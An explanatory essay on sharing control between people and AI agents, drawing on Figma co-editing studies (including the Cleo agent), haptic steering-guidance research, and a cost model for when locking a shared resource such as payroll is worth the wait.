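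Testing the result directly is often easier. For example, the document could include a rule that the number of guests must not exceed the room's capacity. Programmers do this with automated tests, which they should rerun after merging because tests that passed on each copy may fail on the combination. But tests catch only the contradictions that someone thought to write down, so they could miss that a guest uses a wheelchair and the room is up a flight of stairs.

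### Designers who edited alongside an agent

Merging text is also not enough if the agent misunderstands why the user made a change. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, using an agent that worked in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The designer watched the agent draw each element on the canvas and could edit it at any time.

In the first study, ten professional designers each spent 40 minutes on two web-page tasks. Watching the agent made them want to join in. All ten could anticipate its next steps, and several wanted to show it a change instead of describing one. But the agent compared the canvas before and after each step without separating its own changes from the designer's, so it sometimes misread or reversed the designer's edits. The designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and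 saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six of the ten also said experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt.

The researchers then built Cleo, an agent that records which changes the user made. It gives those changes priority, and revises its plan only if they conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Twelve other designers used Cleo for two tasks, making 255 requests in all. The researchers call the agent's work on each request a turn, and they recorded what the designer did during it:

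| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.73% |
| Gave a new instruction | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these in one turn. In 29.8% of turns they left the agent alone throughout.

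Designers counted as working at the same time as the agent when, for example, they adjusted the spacing of a button it was still working on, finished a later part of the job before it got there, or copied an unfinished element and developed the copy elsewhere. Copying is closer to using a separate workspace than to shared editing. The 33.73% figure therefore overstates how often the designer and agent were changing the same thing.

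Some of this work corrected the agent's mistakes, which better models should make less often. But in 14.51% of turns designers wanted to see or use a result early, and in 4.31% the agent's unfinished work gave them an idea. A locked canvas would have kept them from editing at those moments, though they could still have watched and made notes.

The two studies don't show how much Cleo's tracking helped, because they involved different people and tasks, and designers in the second study had more time and a stop button. Son and colleagues didn't compare Cleo with an agent that locked the canvas, or measure whether working together produced better designs. The clearest lesson comes from the first study, in which both parties could edit the canvas but some designers gave up doing so. An agent that reverses its user's edits can end up with exclusive control without a lock.

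### Combining inputs on a steering wheel

Force feedback, as in the steering wheel that gently pushes towards the middle of the lane, combines a driver's input with the automation's. In a simple version, a motor applies a torque of

$$T = K(\theta^* - \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the wheel's current angle, $\theta^*$ is the angle the automation prefers, and $K$ sets how strongly it insists. Suppose $K$ is 0.2 newton-metres per degree. A driver who wants to hold the wheel 10 degrees from the automation's choice has to resist a torque of 2 newton-metres, which is easy with two hands. Doubling $K$ makes the car follow the automation more closely, but also doubles the effort of disagreeing.

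In *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer tested this kind of guidance on bends with 42 people in a driving simulator. With guidance, drivers' largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller than when they steered alone, and they reversed the wheel 16% less often. Full automation reduced the deviation by 35%, but left the driver with nothing to do except supervise, whereas guidance kept the driver's hands on the wheel.

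Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter examined the drawbacks of shared control in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015). Thirty-two people drove a simulator with no steering guidance, with guidance that began only when they were half a metre off course, and with continuous guidance at two strengths. Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, but the force drivers applied varied more, a sign that they and the automation were sometimes pushing against each other. When the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had been using the continuous version steered worse for a short time.

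A driver and the automation can push against each other even when neither is wrong. For example, many drivers cut slightly across bends, and a system that aims for the middle of the lane will resist them each time. De Winter and colleagues conclude that sharing control works better on moderately complex roads, while trading control works better on simple ones, where the automation rarely needs help.

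In most software, the user's and agent's inputs can't be combined as they can in steering, because an action such as sending an email can't be done partway. Even where software could average the two inputs, the result may suit neither party. If the user drags a picture to the left of a page while the agent drags it to the right, it ends up in the middle. Software can, however, show the user what the agent is about to do, as force feedback does. CowPilot highlights the agent's next action and waits five seconds, so the user can object before anything happens, although only one of them ends up acting.

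### When exclusive control is worth its cost

A lock always costs some waiting, while the alternatives cost something only when a conflict occurs. If $w$ is the cost of waiting, $p$ is the probability of a conflict without the lock, and $C$ is the average cost of a conflict, the lock is worth having when

$$pC > w.$$

Suppose an agent needs a spreadsheet for 20 minutes, and the user would lose 10 minutes of work if it were locked. Without a lock, there is a 25% chance of a conflict that takes 8 minutes to fix, so the average loss is 2 minutes, and they should both use the spreadsheet. But if the conflict could send customers the wrong invoices and take two hours to fix, the average loss is 30 minutes, and the user should wait. $C$ also has to include conflicts that nobody notices at the time, such as the dinner in the Library, which usually do more harm than those the software reports.

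Reversibility affects $C$ most. The speed of a conflict also matters, because a person can't step in if the damage happens before they can respond. $p$ is lower when the work divides easily, because the person and the agent rarely need the same part.

| Work | Can they undo it? | How fast does a conflict do harm? | Does it divide easily? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes | Slowly, before release | Yes, into copies | Separate copies, with tests after merging |
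| Editing a report | Yes, with a saved history | Slowly | Mostly, by section | Merging, with a check of the whole report |
| Updating a customer record | Usually | Within minutes or hours | Yes, by record | Version check |
| Using one pointer on a desktop | Sometimes | Within a second | No | Lock, or a second desktop |
| Making bank payments | Often not | At once | Not if they share a balance | Lock |
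| Steering a car | No | Within a second | No | Force feedback, or one driver at a time |

The table is a starting point. Edits to a report become irreversible once someone emails it to a client, and code that runs on a live website can do harm within seconds. In both cases the risk comes from the last step, so the lock needs to cover only that step and the checks just before it.

For example, an agent preparing 200 salary payments can work on a draft for an afternoon while the company's accountant keeps using the accounts. When the draft is ready, the software locks the payroll, and the agent rereads the staff list and bank details in case the accountant has changed them. The accountant reviews any differences and approves the payments, then the software sends them and releases the lock. This way, the payroll is locked for a few minutes instead of an afternoon. If the agent skipped the second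 reading, it could pay the wrong people, because the lock only prevents changes made after it starts.
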